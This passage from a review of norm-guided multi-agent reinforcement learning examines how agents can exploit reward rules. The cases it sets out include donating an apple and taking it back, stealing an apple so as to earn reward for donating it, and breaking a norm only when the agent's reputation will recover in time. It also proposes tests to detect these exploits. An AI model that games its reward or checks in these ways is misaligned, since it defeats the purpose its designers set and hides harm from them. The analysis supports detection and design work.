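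−w + 1 + 0.8 × (0.7w − 1) = 0.2 − 0.44w

This is positive only if w is below about 0.45, where the agent would do better to take the apple and keep it. So a larger weight doesn't open the loophole.

A one-apple difference between the two thresholds keeps agents from collecting extra reward by donating an apple and taking it back. If the penalty started at 11 apples, as the reward does, taking the apple back at 10 would carry no penalty and every extra round would earn at least 0.66. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe both rules for their five-agent game in the same words, as applying when an agent has enough apples to survive. If their code applies both only above 40 apples, an agent could donate its forty-first apple, take it back without penalty and repeat. The researchers checked that agents took apples only when they had too few, but an agent in this cycle could pass that check, since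 it would always have 40 apples when it took one. Their paper reports discounted returns but not the number of donations, so it doesn't show whether this happened. Counting how often an agent takes an apple soon after donating one would be a simple test. In the 2024 game, the number of donations roughly matched what the needy agents and the box required, which suggests that no such cycle occurred there.

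In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) uses the term norm avoidance for a wider problem, in which an agent obeys the letter of a norm but defeats its purpose, for example by deliberately triggering an exception. In one example, a Pac-Man agent must not eat ghosts, except for an orange ghost beside it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

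The donation box also has an exception that lets needy agents take apples freely. An agent with 10 apples could give one away to become needy and then take it back. It would lose one point for the gift and another for spending a step below 10, and regain at most one, so it would lose points overall.

However, an agent can earn reward by creating need in another agent. Suppose the quick agent has enough apples, the box has room, and the slow agent is about to pick up an apple it needs. At a weight of 2.6, the quick agent earns 1 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 1.66 if it takes the apple and then donates it, and nothing if it leaves the apple alone. The slow agent can still get the apple from the box, but the quick agent has been rewarded for repairing a harm it caused. In the data, the slow agent's harvest from the ground would fall as donations rose, but survival rates would not reveal this behavior.

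### Counting episodes as well as averages

One group might commit one violation in each of 100 episodes, while another commits ten violations in each of 10 episodes and none in the other 90. Both average one violation per episode. Discounting aside, an ethical weight treats the two groups as equal, because it multiplies a sum that is the same for both. If ten violations in one episode mean that an agent starves, the second group does far more harm.

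In their August 2026 paper, Singh and colleagues also trained agents with a fixed weight, and the results show how much such a weight can hide. The first two rows of the table are the Craftax agents mentioned earlier, which had the same norm against killing harmless creatures. The researchers tested each kind in about 2,400 episodes:

| Training | Mean game return | Episodes with a violation | Episodes with more than one | Mean violations in the worst tenth |
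|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one violation in each episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average number | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 on the penalty | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the budget broke the norm in more episodes than the agent with the average limit, but it almost never did so twice in the same episode. This is because it kept nearly all its game return, minus 1 point, after one violation and lost nearly all of it after a second. With a return of 35, the episode was worth about 33.9 after one violation and −1.9 after two. The fixed weight took off 1 point per violation, while a kill was worth about 2.5 points in the game.

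Singh and colleagues could not tell the methods apart by average return and average violations alone. They also gave a fixed-weight agent the same running record of its rewards that the budget agent saw. Its worst episodes remained like those of other fixed-weight agents, so the difference came from the training objective, not the extra information.

This is not evidence against a weight above the threshold. With the strictest weights, violations fell almost to zero, and the agents' return of about 31 matched that of the strictest per-episode method. The danger is greatest when a weight is slightly too low or the agents have learned imperfectly, and the designer of a large game can rarely rule out either. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues' figures show that groups with similar averages can differ in spread. With two efficient agents, one had a mean ethical return of 17.5 in the reference group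 and 18.4 after the final training, but the spread was 8.7 in one case and 5.8 in the other.

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward depend on the agent's record. Each agent has a reputation between 0 and 1, which drops when the agent breaks a norm and recovers while the agent behaves well. The environment multiplies each positive reward by the reputation and each negative reward by 2 minus the reputation. The designer sets how fast the reputation recovers.

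In a small grid world, an agent earned 100 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for every other step, and a social norm told it to keep off the lawn. The researchers compared three routes by their discounted return:

| Steps to recover a lost reputation | Shortest route, across the lawn | Another route that touches the lawn | Route around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
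| 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

With quick forgiveness, the agent could cross the lawn and recover its reputation before it collected the prize. A designer could test for this by recording when violations happen and what the agent earns afterwards. An agent that misbehaves only when it has time to recover has learned how forgiveness is timed, rather than the norm.

Varys and colleagues also tried a simulated road junction, where the agent had to match the speeds of simulated human drivers. When recovery took 4 or 15 steps, the agent crossed in about 200 time steps, faster than the drivers' 217 to 225. When recovery took 45 steps, it needed about 225, and its speed differed from the drivers' by 0.8 km/h on average. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.42), but that doesn't prove the speeds were the same. The simulator also replaced any dangerous action with the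 nearest safe one, so the agent's perfect safety record doesn't show what its rewards led it to attempt.

Neither method has a published test with several learning agents. Singh and colleagues leave social dilemmas to future work, and only one vehicle learned in the junction experiment. The reputation method would be harder to use with a group, because an agent's best action depends on its own record, and partners that can't see the record can't predict what it will do. Counting violations per episode is easier to extend. In the donation-box game, the designer could report how many violations each agent committed in each run and how long the worst-off agent spent below the survival threshold, then look at the worst tenth of the runs.
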